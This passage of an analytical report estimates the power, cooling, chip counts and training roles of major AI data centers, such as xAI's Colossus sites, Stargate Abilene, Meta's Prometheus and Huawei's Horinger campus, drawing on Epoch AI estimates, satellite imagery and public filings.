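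### From chillers to cooling towers

At Colossus 1, most of the heat leaves the building in water. Kennedy describes racks from Supermicro that each hold 64 H100s in eight servers, four times as many GPUs as Meta put in a rack. Liquid cools the GPUs and CPUs and passes their heat to a loop of water at the bottom of the rack. Fans cool the smaller components, and a radiator on the back of the rack transfers heat from the warm air to the same water. Pipes carry the water outdoors.

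In 2024, air-cooled chillers cooled the water. They suited the project's tight schedule because a company can place them beside a building and remove them later. But their compressors use a lot of electricity, which was scarce at the site. If compressors used a quarter of a watt to remove each watt of heat, they would need 85 MW to cool 340 MW of computing equipment.

By September 17, 2025, xAI had removed some of the chillers and was adding large cooling towers. This is why Epoch AI's estimate of usable IT power fell from 340 to 268 MW that autumn. xAI probably didn't remove any GPUs, because the estimate returned to exactly 340 MW in November. The next substation wasn't connected yet, so power may have limited the site as much as cooling did. At 268 MW of IT power, the facility needs about 375 MW, which the grid and the 15 permitted turbines could supply. By February 2026, xAI had disconnected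 or removed all the air-cooled chillers.

An analyst who counted only the chillers in September would have wrongly concluded that the site was shrinking. Applying a chiller formula to the new cooling towers would have caused the opposite of Epoch AI's error in Wisconsin.

Cooling towers save electricity but use more water. In 2024 MLGW's chief executive told the city council that the site would use about 1 million gallons a day, according to local television station WREG. Evaporating all of it would remove an average of 106 MW of heat, which is plausible for a site that planned to use 150 MW at its peak. Removing 340 MW by evaporation alone would take about 3.2 million gallons a day, just under 1 percent of MLGW's record daily supply. xAI is paying for a plant that would supply this site and other industrial users with up to 13 million gallons of treated wastewater a day.

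### Floor space and land

Most sources give the building's area as about 785,000 square feet (72,900 square meters). This works out as follows:

| | September 2024 | From November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| IT power | 139 MW | 340 MW |
| IT power per square meter of building | 1.9 kW | 4.7 kW |

The computing equipment needs 2.4 times as much power as before on the same floor. In 2024 it needed less power per square meter than Google's building in Omaha, which needs 3 kW, and a year later it needed much more. An estimate from the size of the roof would therefore have been too high at first and then too low. At 64 GPUs each, the racks for the first 100,000 GPUs would cover only about 1 percent of the building, not counting aisles.

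Published figures for the land range from 217 to 580 acres because they cover different parcels. Colossus 1 itself stands on 217 acres (0.88 square kilometers), according to CoStar News' *Musk's rocket firm buys Memphis data center for AI projects* (2026), which reported SpaceX's purchase of the property in May 2026. The building covers about 8 percent of that land. The previous owner acquired an additional 580 acres of industrial land with the factory (Ritter and Kirk, 2025, *Former Electrolux facility to house one of the world's largest supercomputers*). Surrett's *XAI approved to lease 552 acres in Southwest Memphis for expansion* describes land that an affiliate of xAI would lease, some of which may be part of the 580 acres.

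### What the Grok 3 and Grok 4 runs drew

xAI released Grok 3 on February 17, 2025, the date on which Epoch AI puts the site at 200,000 GPUs. Most of the run must have taken place earlier, when the site was smaller. Epoch AI estimates that it took 3.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, about nine times as much computation as Llama 3.1 405B, and drew 110 MW. Its formula allows about 1.4 kW per H100, so 110 MW corresponds to roughly 80,000 GPUs.

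The timeline allows a rough check on that number. Meta's H100s averaged about 400 trillion FLOP per second in the main stage of the Llama run. At that speed, 80,000 GPUs would need 127 days to do the estimated computation. The release came 168 days after September 2, when the site reached 100,000 GPUs. Training for that entire period would still have required at least 60,000 GPUs. The check depends on the estimate of computation, which may itself rest on an assumed number of chips.

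The first 100,000 GPUs were in four halls of 25,000. Lockwood reports a rumor that the halls were not designed to run as one system. A single hall would have needed more than 400 days to train Grok 3, so if Epoch AI's estimate is right, xAI must have used at least three halls for the run. In February 2025 the company also reported jobs on more than 150,000 GPUs.

Grok 4's training power is harder to estimate. xAI trained the model at Colossus 1 and released it in July 2025. The table's low case is the 80,000 GPUs used for Grok 3, its middle case is the 150,000 used for the February jobs, and its high case is all 200,000 H100s and H200s, the most the run could have used before the July expansion.

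| Run | GPUs | Facility capacity needed | Likely average draw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 3 | 80,000 | 156 MW | 121 MW |
| Grok 4, low | 80,000 | 156 MW | 121 MW |
| Grok 4, middle | 150,000 | 292 MW | 228 MW |
| Grok 4, high | 200,000 | 389 MW | 304 MW |

Grok 3 therefore drew about 110 to 120 MW. The capacity it needed was 80 percent of the site's total in the autumn of 2024, but only 40 percent by the day of its release. The range for Grok 4 is 120 to 300 MW. Without a chip count for the run, there is little reason to favor one part of that range, except that xAI had already run jobs near the middle of it.

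Those large jobs probably ran mostly on gas. Epoch AI judged that the new 142 MW substation was still not quite connected on March 6, 2025, which would have limited the site to 50 MW from the grid. A job on 150,000 GPUs would draw about 228 MW, so the turbines would have had to supply around 180 MW.

A bigger training run would have needed chips at another site. SpaceX, which had taken over xAI, had problems with latency and mismatched chips when it tried to link Colossus 1 to its other data centers, according to a Bloomberg report cited in *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026).

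### How the site became known

On June 5, 2024, after several days of rumors, the Greater Memphis Chamber announced that xAI would build the world's largest supercomputer in the city. Musk later posted the breakdown of GPU types on X and approved Kennedy's tour of the building. These disclosures by xAI and its local partners are better evidence than any estimate of GPT-4's cluster has had.

The Daily Memphian's *Where will xAI rank among Memphis water users?* (2024) reported, based on records obtained under a state records law, that xAI could become one of MLGW's five largest customers. That summer the utility's chief executive gave the city council a figure of 150 MW, which is 5 percent of the utility's normal summer peak. Officials had negotiated privately with xAI for months before the announcement, and the process surprised some local leaders.

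Permit records did not at first show how many turbines xAI was running, because there were no permits. The Southern Environmental Law Center asked the county for them, and the county replied on August 1, 2024 that it had no applications for the address and no meeting notes about the project. According to Fortune (2025), officials said that an exemption let the turbines run for up to 364 days without a permit, which the center's lawyers disputed. xAI applied in January 2025 to run 15 turbines permanently, but aerial photographs three months later showed more than twice that many.

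According to the Southern Environmental Law Center's *Inside Memphis' fight against xAI*, the center had a partner organization, Southwings, fly over Colossus 1 on April 9, 2025, and found 35 turbines. The center's thermal images followed on April 24. Pearson and colleagues had already used commercial satellite images to count the turbines in August 2024, and had identified the larger turbine model from photographs taken at the edge of the property.

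Residents noticed the turbines before the lawyers did, and their reports led the center to request the permits. Hundreds of people came to the county's hearing in April 2025. In May, the NAACP's *xAI Data Center* (2025), a letter to the health department and the utility, complained that officials had kept the community uninformed.

### If xAI had kept silent

Without xAI's publicity, outsiders would not have had the GPU counts or the most direct evidence linking Colossus 1 to Grok. They would still have had most of the other evidence, although some of it existed only because of the turbines.

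Utilities keep records of large power requests whether or not the customer announces them. MLGW, the Memphis utility, and the Tennessee Valley Authority, the federal agency that supplies its power, require an engineering study for any new load of 5 MW or more, which is about 2,600 H100s with their cooling. The authority's board also had to approve xAI's 150 MW. Someone would have had to ask for the records, and they wouldn't have shown what the electricity was for, but they would have supported a fair estimate of the site's size. The 300 MW that xAI had requested by 2025 implies between 154,000 and 216,000 H100s.

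Residents would still have seen the turbines, which were visible from the factory's address, according to The Daily Memphian's *Permits not required for temporary xAI turbines*. The June announcement had already given people a reason to look at the site, so the photographs and the permit dispute would probably have followed, though more slowly.

The public evidence of the cluster would have been much weaker if xAI had waited for the grid. The building looks like an ordinary warehouse from outside, and a site with enough grid power needs no turbines running day and night. The remaining signs would have been the chillers, the substations and the utility's records, which outsiders can find but few would look for. Waiting would have delayed the first 100,000 GPUs by at least six months, because the new substation was not connected until after early March 2025. The first 25,000 GPUs needed about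 as much power as one of Meta's clusters of the same period, which was in a building that already had its power supply and drew no comparable attention.

If xAI had said nothing about the site, identifying it as the user would have been harder than noticing the site, but possible. The company advertised jobs in Memphis, and Michigan Public (2024) reported that flight logs showed Musk's private jet traveling to the city and back twice a month after xAI's arrival. Linking Colossus 1 to Grok 3 would have depended on a leak, because nothing in the permits, the utility's records or the images connects them.

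## The gigawatt sites of 2025 and 2026

Colossus 1 has about 340 MW of IT power. By the end of November 2026, five other American sites had roughly two to four times as much, and two of them had more than a gigawatt. The table gives Epoch AI's latest estimates for those five and for two others with even larger plans.

| Site | Owner of the chips | Operating IT power | H100-equivalents | Planned IT power |
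|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2, Tennessee | SpaceXAI | 1,246 MW | 1,475,000 | 1,531 MW in 2027 |
| New Carlisle, Indiana | Amazon | 1,037 MW | 818,000 | 1,925 MW in 2028 |
| Stargate Abilene, Texas | Oracle | 824 MW | 1,019,000 | Complete |
| Prometheus, Ohio | Meta | 676 MW | 770,000 | 1,022 MW in 2028 |
| Fairwater Atlanta, Georgia | Microsoft | 636 MW | 769,000 | Complete |
| Fairwater Wisconsin | Microsoft | 369 MW | 446,000 | 2,263 MW in 2028 |
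| Hyperion, Louisiana | Meta | 0 MW | 0 | 2,064 MW at the end of 2029 |

These estimates change quickly. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), dated November 6, still put Colossus 2 at 946 MW, behind New Carlisle, and projected that Hyperion would reach 1,632 MW in 2028. Three weeks later, Epoch AI's *Meta Hyperion* (2026) projected 1,117 MW at the end of 2028 and 2,064 MW at the end of 2029.

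Some of the power counted as operating is also a projection. Epoch AI counts two buildings at New Carlisle (127 MW), two at Abilene (206 MW) and eight tents at Prometheus (205 MW) as running because construction schedules or company documents suggested they would be by now. Without them, New Carlisle has 910 MW, Abilene 618 MW and Prometheus 471 MW.

Facility power is higher than IT power. At the peak PUEs that Epoch AI usually assumes, Colossus 2 needs about 1,740 MW and New Carlisle about 1,240 MW.

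### Chips, land, cooling and power supply

| Site | Accelerators | Land and buildings | Cooling | Power source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 | About 580,000 Nvidia GB200 and GB300 GPUs | 100 acres, plus a separate power plant | Air-cooled chillers and dry coolers | Gas turbines and batteries |
| New Carlisle | Over 1 million Amazon Trainium2 chips | 1,200 acres, 18 buildings so far | Outside air | Grid |
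| Abilene | 400,000 Nvidia Blackwell GPUs | 875 acres, 372,000 m² in 8 buildings | Air-cooled chillers | Grid and gas turbines |
| Prometheus | About 300,000 Nvidia B300 GPUs | 740 to 1,540 acres, buildings and tents | Chillers at some buildings | Grid and gas turbines |
| Fairwater Wisconsin | About 175,000 Nvidia B200 GPUs | 315 acres, 111,500 m² in the first 3 buildings | Mostly dry coolers | Grid |
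| Hyperion | None yet | Over 2,500 acres, 9 buildings | Under construction | New gas plants |

Each of these Nvidia GPUs is equivalent to 2.53 H100s, so the GPU counts for Colossus 2, Prometheus and Fairwater are Epoch AI's H100-equivalents divided by 2.53. By the same calculation, Fairwater Atlanta has about 300,000 GPUs in four buildings. Blackwell is Nvidia's name for the generation that includes the B200 and B300.

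Amazon built New Carlisle for Anthropic. The site has no visible fans to count, so Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle* (2026) relies on finished roofs, backup generators, regulatory filings and an October 2025 statement by the head of Amazon's cloud business that about 500,000 Trainium2 chips were running. Epoch AI matched that number to seven buildings with 398 MW of IT power, or 0.8 kW per chip. At the same ratio, the 16 buildings running by March 2026 would hold 1.1 million chips.

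Cleanview's *OpenAI's Stargate Data Centers Are Taking Longer and Costing More* supports these figures, dating the first 500 MW to June 2025 and the first gigawatt to March 2026. Epoch AI's estimates for those months, assuming a peak PUE of 1.2, are 478 and 1,092 MW of facility power. The site takes its power from the grid. DataCenterNews' *AWS's $11bn Indiana data centre powers Anthropic's AI growth* (2025) reports that New Carlisle became "fully operational" in October 2025, but only seven of its 30 planned buildings were running then.

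Microsoft similarly announced in June 2026 that Fairwater Wisconsin was fully operational and described it as the world's most powerful supercomputer, according to w.media's *Microsoft's US$ 3.3 billion Wisconsin data center goes live ahead of schedule* (2026). Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Wisconsin* (2026) lists one of the 11 planned buildings as running. Colossus 2 had more than twice as much computing capacity that month, so Microsoft's claim to the most powerful supercomputer could be right only if it refers to GPUs on a single network.

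Lockwood used photos to identify Fairwater Wisconsin as a 450 MW data center project. That fits Epoch AI's figure of 369 MW of IT power, which becomes 443 MW with a peak PUE of 1.2. More than 90 percent of the facility uses dry coolers, which Epoch AI once mistook for cooling towers. Lockwood counts the cooling plant as one of the site's three buildings. Tom's Hardware's *Microsoft announces 'world's most powerful' AI data center* gives their total area as 1.2 million square feet.

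The Fairwater buildings have two stories to keep the GPUs close together and reduce delays between them, according to Microsoft's *From Wisconsin to Atlanta*. Measuring only the roof area would miss half the computing floor.

Land area is a poor guide to power at this scale too. Cleanview lists Colossus 2 at 100 acres, a twelfth of New Carlisle's land, although Colossus 2 has more IT power. Its turbines stand on another property, and xAI put the computers in existing buildings. According to Cleanview, one building is about 1 million square feet, and another, a former warehouse just across the state line in Mississippi, is about 810,000. If these two buildings held all of the 946 MW of IT power that Epoch AI estimated in June 2026, they had 5.6 kW per square meter. Abilene has 2.2 kW per square meter, based on the 4 million square feet in TechRepublic's *Stargate Attracts More Funding for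 Texas-Sized AI Factory*.

### Colossus 2: checking the company's figures

SpaceX took over xAI in February 2026 and then applied to sell shares to the public, which meant describing its AI business to investors. SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) gives the number of GPUs and the "compute power" for each stage of the company's clusters. The ratio of the two shows what the company means by compute power.

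| Cluster | GPUs | Compute power | Power per GPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 1, first stage | 100,000 H100 | 130 MW | 1.30 kW |
| Colossus 2, first stage | 110,000 GB200 | 210 MW | 1.91 kW |
| Colossus 2, second stage | 110,000 GB300 | 220 MW | 2.00 kW |
| Colossus 2, third stage | At least 220,000 GB300 | Over 400 MW | About 1.8 kW |
| Colossus 2, total | At least 440,000 | Over 830 MW | About 1.9 kW |

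SpaceX must mean GPUs, not two-GPU superchips, when it says "processors", because 1.91 kW would not cover even a superchip's two GPUs, which Nvidia rates at up to 1.2 kW each.

An NVL72 rack needs 1.53 times the power of its GPUs, or 1.84 kW per GPU. SpaceX's figures for the first two stages are 4 to 9 percent above that, so they are close to server power. The figure for Colossus 1 is also close to Nvidia's rating of 1.275 kW per GPU for a server with eight H100s. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026) therefore treats compute power as server power. Multiplying by 1.14 for switches, storage and other equipment gives 239 MW of IT power after the first stage, 490 MW after the second and 946 MW after the third.

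SpaceX's 830 MW of compute power may already be IT power, which would include switches and storage. SpaceX defines a similar measure, "Nameplate Compute Draw", as the number of installed GPUs times their "all-in power draw", excluding cooling, electrical losses and other building overhead. It does not list switches and storage among the exclusions.

Epoch AI compared its figure with two estimates that don't depend on the number of chips.

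| Basis for June 2026 | IT power |
|---|---|
| SpaceX's 830 MW, read as server power | 946 MW |
| SpaceX's 830 MW, read as IT power | 830 MW |
| Cooling equipment in satellite images | About 850 MW |
| Gas turbines | About 900 MW |

In mid-May, Cleanview counted about 59 turbines with a combined capacity of 1.3 gigawatts, and the site had no utility power. Dividing that capacity by a peak PUE of 1.4 gives the turbine estimate of about 930 MW for the computing equipment.

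The cooling estimate fits the lower reading of SpaceX's figure better, though the power per GPU is more consistent with the higher one. The two readings differ by 14 percent, which is too close to tell apart using estimates from cooling equipment. Those estimates are accurate enough to confirm Epoch AI's conclusion that SpaceX had installed most or all of the third stage.

In January 2026, Musk announced that Colossus 2 was the first AI site to reach a gigawatt. According to 3DTested's *Elon Musk's xAI Colossus 2 is nowhere near 1 gigawatt capacity* (2026), however, Epoch AI found only about 350 MW of cooling capacity there. That could support about 160,000 GPUs at 2.15 kW of IT power each. The 550,000 GPUs that the site was supposed to have would need nearly 1,200 MW.

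SpaceX told investors that it was the first company with a "coherent gigawatt-scale AI training cluster", but the gigawatt is the total for Colossus 1 and Colossus 2, and it seems to include GPUs that weren't running yet. On March 31, 2026, SpaceX counted 1.0 GW of installed GPUs. Colossus 1 accounts for about 300 MW of that in server power, and the first two stages of Colossus 2 for 430 MW. Most of the remaining 270 MW was probably equipment for the third stage.

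Epoch AI's latest estimate, 1,246 MW of IT power, implies about 140,000 more GPUs than in June. In August, other researchers counted 69 turbines with a combined rating of 1,771 MW, which is 1.42 times the new estimate. The turbines could therefore supply the site at full load, but with almost no reserve.

### Abilene: six estimates of one building

Abilene is the first site of Stargate, a $500 billion project of OpenAI, Oracle and the investment company SoftBank. The data center developer Crusoe built it as eight similar buildings, so analysts can estimate the site's power by multiplying one building's power by eight.

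Epoch AI's six estimates of facility power per building range from 139 to 190 MW and are based partly on companies' reports of power capacity and partly on its own models of cooling and chips. At those values, facility power for the whole site would be 1.1 to 1.5 GW. The table reconstructs four such estimates from public figures, and these may differ from Epoch AI's six.

| Evidence | Calculation | Facility power per building |
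|---|---|---|
| Oracle's delivery figure | 618 MW of IT power / 6 buildings × 1.4 | 144 MW |
| Crusoe's chip count | 50,000 GPUs × 1.2 kW × 1.53 × 1.14 × 1.4 | 147 MW |
| Planned power for the campus | 1,200 MW / 8 buildings | 150 MW |
| Capacity of the two substations | (200 MW + 1,000 MW) / 8 buildings | 150 MW |

Epoch AI chose 147 MW as the most trustworthy and consistent value, and the reconstruction from the chip count gives exactly the same figure. Crusoe reported 103 MW of IT power per building, which gives about the same result with a peak PUE of roughly 1.4, a reasonable value for closed-loop cooling with air-cooled chillers in a Texas summer.

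In September 2026, an Oracle executive told investors that the company had delivered six buildings with 618 MW in total (Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* (2026)). That is 103 MW per building, which matches the plan, but it is not fully independent evidence because Oracle and Crusoe may both be quoting the same design figure.

The substation estimate works only for the finished campus. When two buildings were running, the site had one substation of about 200 MW. Epoch AI considers that enough for both buildings, but at 147 MW each they would have needed 294 MW at full load, some of it from the gas turbines next to them.

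To estimate a site's power, analysts need to know how many buildings are running as well as the power of each. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026), published on April 17, estimated that four buildings were operating, with 0.6 gigawatts of facility power. Five days later, Oracle announced that 200 megawatts was operational, which is the IT power of two buildings. Epoch AI then moved the start date of buildings 3 and 4 to late May. Both had looked complete in a March image, though fewer cars were parked outside them than outside the first two.

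### One campus or a patchwork

Meta's Prometheus is much harder to measure than Abilene because it combines Meta's own data center buildings, rented ones, and aluminum-framed fabric tents. They stretch the whole length of a business park in New Albany, Ohio. The table breaks down the total using dates and power figures from Epoch AI's *Meta Prometheus* (2026).

| Part of Prometheus | IT power | Start of operation |
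|---|---|---|
| Six buildings, including a rented one | 368 MW | October 2025 to January 2026 |
| Six tents next to the Socrates South gas plant | 154 MW | August to November 2026 |
| Six tents served by the Socrates North gas plant | 154 MW | November 2026, estimated |
| Three buildings rented from Vantage | 192 MW | January to July 2027, planned |
| Six more tents with a third gas plant | 154 MW | July 2028, planned |

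Each tent has about 26 MW of IT power, a quarter as much as a building at Abilene. Epoch AI projects 1,022 MW for all 27 structures.

The tents' power supply makes part of the estimate easier to check. Socrates South and Socrates North can each generate 200 MW, and Cleanview's *Meta New Albany (Socrates)* reports that neither is connected to the grid. Each supplies six tents whose computers together need 154 MW, which leaves 46 MW for cooling and losses, or a peak PUE of 1.3.

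On August 31, 2026, the company RAAD filmed Socrates South and its tents with an infrared drone camera. The running turbines had a combined capacity of about 139 MW, or 69 percent of the plant's total, and the roof vents of four of the six tents (67 percent) were warm. Because the two percentages are close, the video is good evidence that four tents were operating. A satellite image from May had shown the same tents structurally complete but not yet running.

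The buildings connected to the grid can't be checked this way, and the park has other large data centers. While looking for parts of Prometheus, Epoch AI found sites belonging to Amazon and Microsoft. *Meta's Prometheus and Google's Central Ohio AI Cluster* (Measured AI, 2026) places a Google campus directly across the road. An analyst could therefore easily assign a building to the wrong company. Published land areas also vary because Meta has owned land there since 2017. *Meta's Dual-Track Data Center Strategy* (Data Center Frontier) gives 740 acres for the tract used for Prometheus, while Measured AI gives more than 1,540 acres for Prometheus and Meta's older campus together.

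Even Abilene is no longer a single-customer site. OpenAI planned to expand it to 2.1 gigawatts but dropped the plan, and Microsoft has since agreed with Crusoe to use an adjacent 900-megawatt site. Attributing everything Crusoe builds there to OpenAI could overstate OpenAI's capacity by 75%.

Meta is returning to a single campus with Hyperion. Its nine buildings stand on a site more than three times the size of Central Park. The utility Entergy plans two neighboring gas plants totaling 1,508 MW by the end of 2028. Meta says the site could eventually reach 5 GW.

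### Which models trained there

SpaceX told investors in a June 2026 filing that Colossus 2 was training its next models, including Grok 5, which is the clearest link between one of these sites and a named model. An earlier version of the filing, quoted by Willison (2026), also mentions Grok 5, in the same passage that describes renting capacity to other companies. SpaceX did not say how many GPUs the run used.

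When SpaceX submitted the filing, the first two stages of Colossus 2 were running, with 220,000 GPUs and about 490 MW of IT power, and the third was not yet fully operational. Grok 5 therefore could not have used more than 220,000 GPUs at the time, unless SpaceX had already added part of the third stage to the run. It probably used fewer, because Anthropic's access to SpaceX's computers began in May and increased in June.

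By August, Epoch AI listed SpaceXAI, Anthropic and the coding-tool maker Cursor as the users of Colossus 2. According to Wccftech's *SpaceX rented out Colossus 1 over its mish mash of GPUs* (2026), the AI developer Reflection also agreed to pay $150 million a month for GPUs at Colossus 2 from July. The site's growth from 490 to 1,246 MW between April and November therefore doesn't mean that SpaceX's own training runs became 2.5 times as large.

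Microsoft also shares its sites. Herrera (2025) reported in the Wall Street Journal that OpenAI, the French developer Mistral AI and xAI would use Fairwater Atlanta, along with Microsoft's own model developers. Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Atlanta* (2026) lists only OpenAI and Microsoft, and marks both as likely. The companies have not published how they divide the 636 MW.

For New Carlisle, Abilene, Prometheus and the Fairwater sites, Epoch AI's profiles name the companies using the chips but no particular model. Anthropic is the only listed user of New Carlisle and OpenAI the only one of Abilene, so they plausibly trained some of their recent models there. But the companies could also use the sites to run experiments or answer users' requests. Hyperion can't have trained anything yet.

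A site's capacity therefore sets only an upper limit on the size of a training run, and only if the run stays at that site. Microsoft has built dedicated high-speed connections between its Fairwater sites. The Atlanta and Wisconsin sites have a combined 1,005 MW of IT power, so a run across both could be larger than either site allows. Meta is also adapting its software to train models across distant data centers.

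### How early the construction was visible

Satellites recorded work on all of these sites long before the computers were running. The table uses the dates Epoch AI found in old images.

| Site | Land clearing began | First computers running | Time between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prometheus | April 2022 | October 2025 | 42 months |
| Fairwater Atlanta | April 2023 | October 2025 | 30 months |
| Fairwater Wisconsin | July 2023 | April 2026 | 33 months |
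| New Carlisle | February 2024 | June 2025 | 16 months |
| Abilene | May 2024 | September 2025 | 16 months |
| Hyperion | December 2024 | Not yet | Over 23 months |
| Colossus 2 | February 2025 | October 2025 | Under 8 months |

Colossus 2 was fastest because it started with an existing building. SpaceX says it brought the first stage online in 91 days and the second in 64. The land clearing that Epoch AI noticed was next to the building. The work that began at Prometheus in 2022 was for ordinary-looking Meta buildings, so the image would have shown a new data center but not a plan for a gigawatt cluster.

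Outsiders could see the construction, but they usually learned its purpose from the companies and their partners. Microsoft announced its Wisconsin project in 2024, at least five months after clearing began, and Crusoe described Abilene in its 2024 impact report. The permit application for Abilene's first two buildings also included blueprints. Amazon gave the New York Times a tour of New Carlisle in June 2025. Microsoft presented Fairwater Atlanta in November 2025, 31 months after clearing began and about a month after Epoch AI thinks the first buildings started operating.

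In May 2025, Memphis's public utility reported in a published document that it was studying between 260 MW and 1.1 GW of grid power for Colossus 2, although xAI had not made a final request. The research firm SemiAnalysis later published data on the site that it had previously sold to clients, according to OODAloop's *xAI's Colossus 2 First Gigawatt Datacenter in the World*.

Outsiders can follow a site's progress closely once they know where it is. Epoch AI saw from images that Microsoft had paused the second phase in Wisconsin in January 2025. By May 2026, Microsoft had regraded part of the land for nine buildings in place of its original design.

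Completion dates are harder to predict. In November 2025, Epoch AI published the dates when it expected sites to pass one gigawatt of facility power. It expected New Carlisle to pass that level in January 2026 and Colossus 2 in February, but New Carlisle passed it in March and Colossus 2 by June. It expected Fairwater Atlanta to come close in March, but with a peak PUE of 1.2 the finished site needs only about 760 MW. It expected Prometheus to pass one gigawatt in May, but the site still needed less than 900 MW at the end of November.

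## Small and poorly documented clusters

Strong models have also come from clusters hundreds of times smaller than the gigawatt sites. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024, on a cluster with about 3 MW of IT power, roughly 1/400 of what Colossus 2 has now. In the company's own tests, the model performed about as well as leading American models such as GPT-4o.

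### DeepSeek-V3 on 2,048 chips

DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-V3 on a cluster of 2,048 H800s, according to DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). The H800 is a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for China to comply with US export rules. It exchanges data with other chips more slowly than the H100 but has the same peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic and the same 700 W rating. DeepSeek lists the GPU-hours for each stage of training, and dividing their total by 2,048 gives the length of the run.

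| Stage | GPU-hours | Days on 2,048 GPUs |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 2,664,000 | 54.2 |
| Extension to longer texts | 119,000 | 2.4 |
| Post-training, which turns the model into an assistant | 5,000 | 0.1 |
| Total | 2,788,000 | 56.7 |

The GPUs would fill 256 servers. At 10.2 kW each, the servers would need 2.6 MW, and switches and storage would raise IT power to 3.0 MW. A peak PUE of 1.4 brings facility power to 4.2 MW, about a fifth of what GPT-4's cluster needed. A conventional data center of 10 to 25 MW could hold several such clusters. At Nvidia's recommended four servers per rack, the servers would take up only 64 racks.

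DeepSeek's reported GPU-hours are plausible if its token count is right. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for each token, a word or piece of a word. As a rule of thumb, training takes six FLOP per active parameter per token: two to process the token and four to work out how to adjust the parameters. DeepSeek trained the model on 14.8 trillion tokens, which comes to 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The cluster could be small mainly because this is only about a sixth of the estimate for GPT-4. To finish in the reported GPU-hours, each GPU would have averaged about 340 trillion FLOP per second during pre-training, compared with 400 trillion for Meta's H100s in the Llama 3 run.

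DeepSeek's GPU-hour total covers only the official training run, not earlier research and test runs. The widely repeated cost of $5.6 million, which assumes a rental price of $2 per GPU-hour, also leaves them out. Final runs took less than a quarter of research computing at the three developers that Ostrovsky examined. If the same was true at DeepSeek, the company used more than 11 million GPU-hours, which 2,048 GPUs can supply in about seven and a half months. Including the earlier work would therefore make the model far more expensive, but DeepSeek would not necessarily have needed a larger facility.

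*Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025) presents DeepSeek's small GPU count as an engineering achievement, contrasting "just 2,048" GPUs with the tens or hundreds of thousands at companies such as Google, xAI and Meta. DeepSeek's technical report does not give the cluster's location.

### A rented space in Atlanta

xAI has a second, much smaller cluster of 12,448 GPUs in Atlanta. It occupies part of a data center that the company QTS rents to several customers. Epoch AI's *xAI QTS Atlanta* puts its IT power at 17 MW, and the servers' rated power gives the same result.

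| Level | Calculation | Power |
|---|---|---|
| H100 servers | 11,000 × 1,275 W | 14.0 MW |
| A100 servers | 1,448 × 813 W | 1.2 MW |
| IT power | 15.2 MW × 1.14 | 17.3 MW |
| Facility power | 17.3 MW × 1.4 | 24 MW |

Epoch AI may have the mix of chips slightly wrong. Teslarati, citing a Business Insider report, says about 3 percent of the GPUs, or some 370, were A100s. It says X, Musk's social media company, supplied all of these and 11,000 H100s. If xAI supplied the remaining 1,000 or so GPUs and they were also H100s, IT power would be 18 MW. Either way, the cluster needs about as much power as the one that trained GPT-4.

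Satellite images would not have revealed xAI's cluster on the QTS campus. X had leased space there for more than a decade, and Epoch AI saw no significant change to the building between February 2025, when the cluster probably started running, and July 2026. Other tenants share the building, so Epoch AI can't tell how much of the building's cooling serves xAI.

Outsiders learned of the project because X wanted a lower property tax on $700 million of AI equipment. The minutes of the Development Authority of Fulton County's *Regular Meeting Held on Tuesday, December 5, 2023* (2023) list the company, address, amount and purpose, and record a 4–4 tie. The minutes of the *Regular Meeting Held on Tuesday, January 23, 2024* (2024) record the board's approval of the request. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Fulton board approves controversial $10M tax break for Elon Musk’s X* (2024) reported that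 X's project lead told the board all but $200 million of the equipment had already gone to the data center. According to Data Center Dynamics, X had bought about 10,000 GPUs in April 2023, so the public probably heard of the project after much of the hardware had arrived.

The minutes don't mention xAI or a number of GPUs in describing the request, but the $700 million allows a rough estimate of the equipment's IT power. Epoch AI assumes that servers and network equipment cost about $26 billion per gigawatt of IT power. At that price, $700 million would buy about 27 MW, roughly 60 percent more than the cluster has.

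xAI's role became public a year later. A journalist obtained the final tax agreement, dated the day after Christmas 2024, through a freedom of information request, and it names both companies (Mathews (2025), in *Elon Musk’s xAI is buying equipment*). Kwanza Hall, the chairman of the authority's board, told Mathews that xAI had talked about using the center at least partly to train Grok. Business Insider published the GPU count in February 2025, based on documents that the companies had submitted to the authority. The documents describe the purpose as AI products for X, including language models and search, which doesn't tie the cluster to any particular version of Grok.

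The tax break was worth about $10.1 million over ten years. If X had paid the full tax, there would have been little public information about the cluster beyond a job advertisement and a few LinkedIn profiles.

### Huawei's campus in Horinger

At Huawei's Horinger campus in Inner Mongolia, outsiders can see the buildings clearly but have to infer which chips are inside. *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) combines satellite images with data on Huawei's chip sales and local documents.

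The campus has three zones of nearly identical three-story buildings. In the North zone, one roof has three cooling towers and a few small chillers, and the one next to it has no visible cooling equipment. The roofs in the South zone have many more units. Cottier and Bye therefore left out the North zone and estimated the cooling capacity of four finished buildings in the other two zones. Their model gives 286 MW of IT power.

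Epoch AI's profile of the site lists only 170 MW as operating. Epoch AI reduces the 286 MW to about 216 MW to allow for empty racks, because the reported occupancy in the surrounding district is about 76 percent. It then subtracts 46 MW for one of the four buildings, which had shown no sign of running, although the local government announced in September 2026 that the building had passed a completion check.

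To estimate computing capacity, Cottier and Bye assumed that Huawei fills each building with the chips it was selling four months earlier. This gives about 105,000 of its Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of the older 910B. A 910C has about 0.76 times the computing capacity of an H100, so they estimate that the site has about 81,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90 percent interval of 36,000 to 141,000. The estimate is uncertain because the cooling units' real capacity could be well above or below the model's estimate, the occupancy rate is for a whole district, and the chip types are inferred from sales.

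The estimate fits what analysts know about Huawei's production. It implies that by August 2026 the site held about 11 percent of all the 910Cs sold in time to be installed there. Cottier and Bye searched China's main data center hubs and found only two sites likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger. They think the Horinger campus probably serves many kinds of users, and they name no model that trained there.

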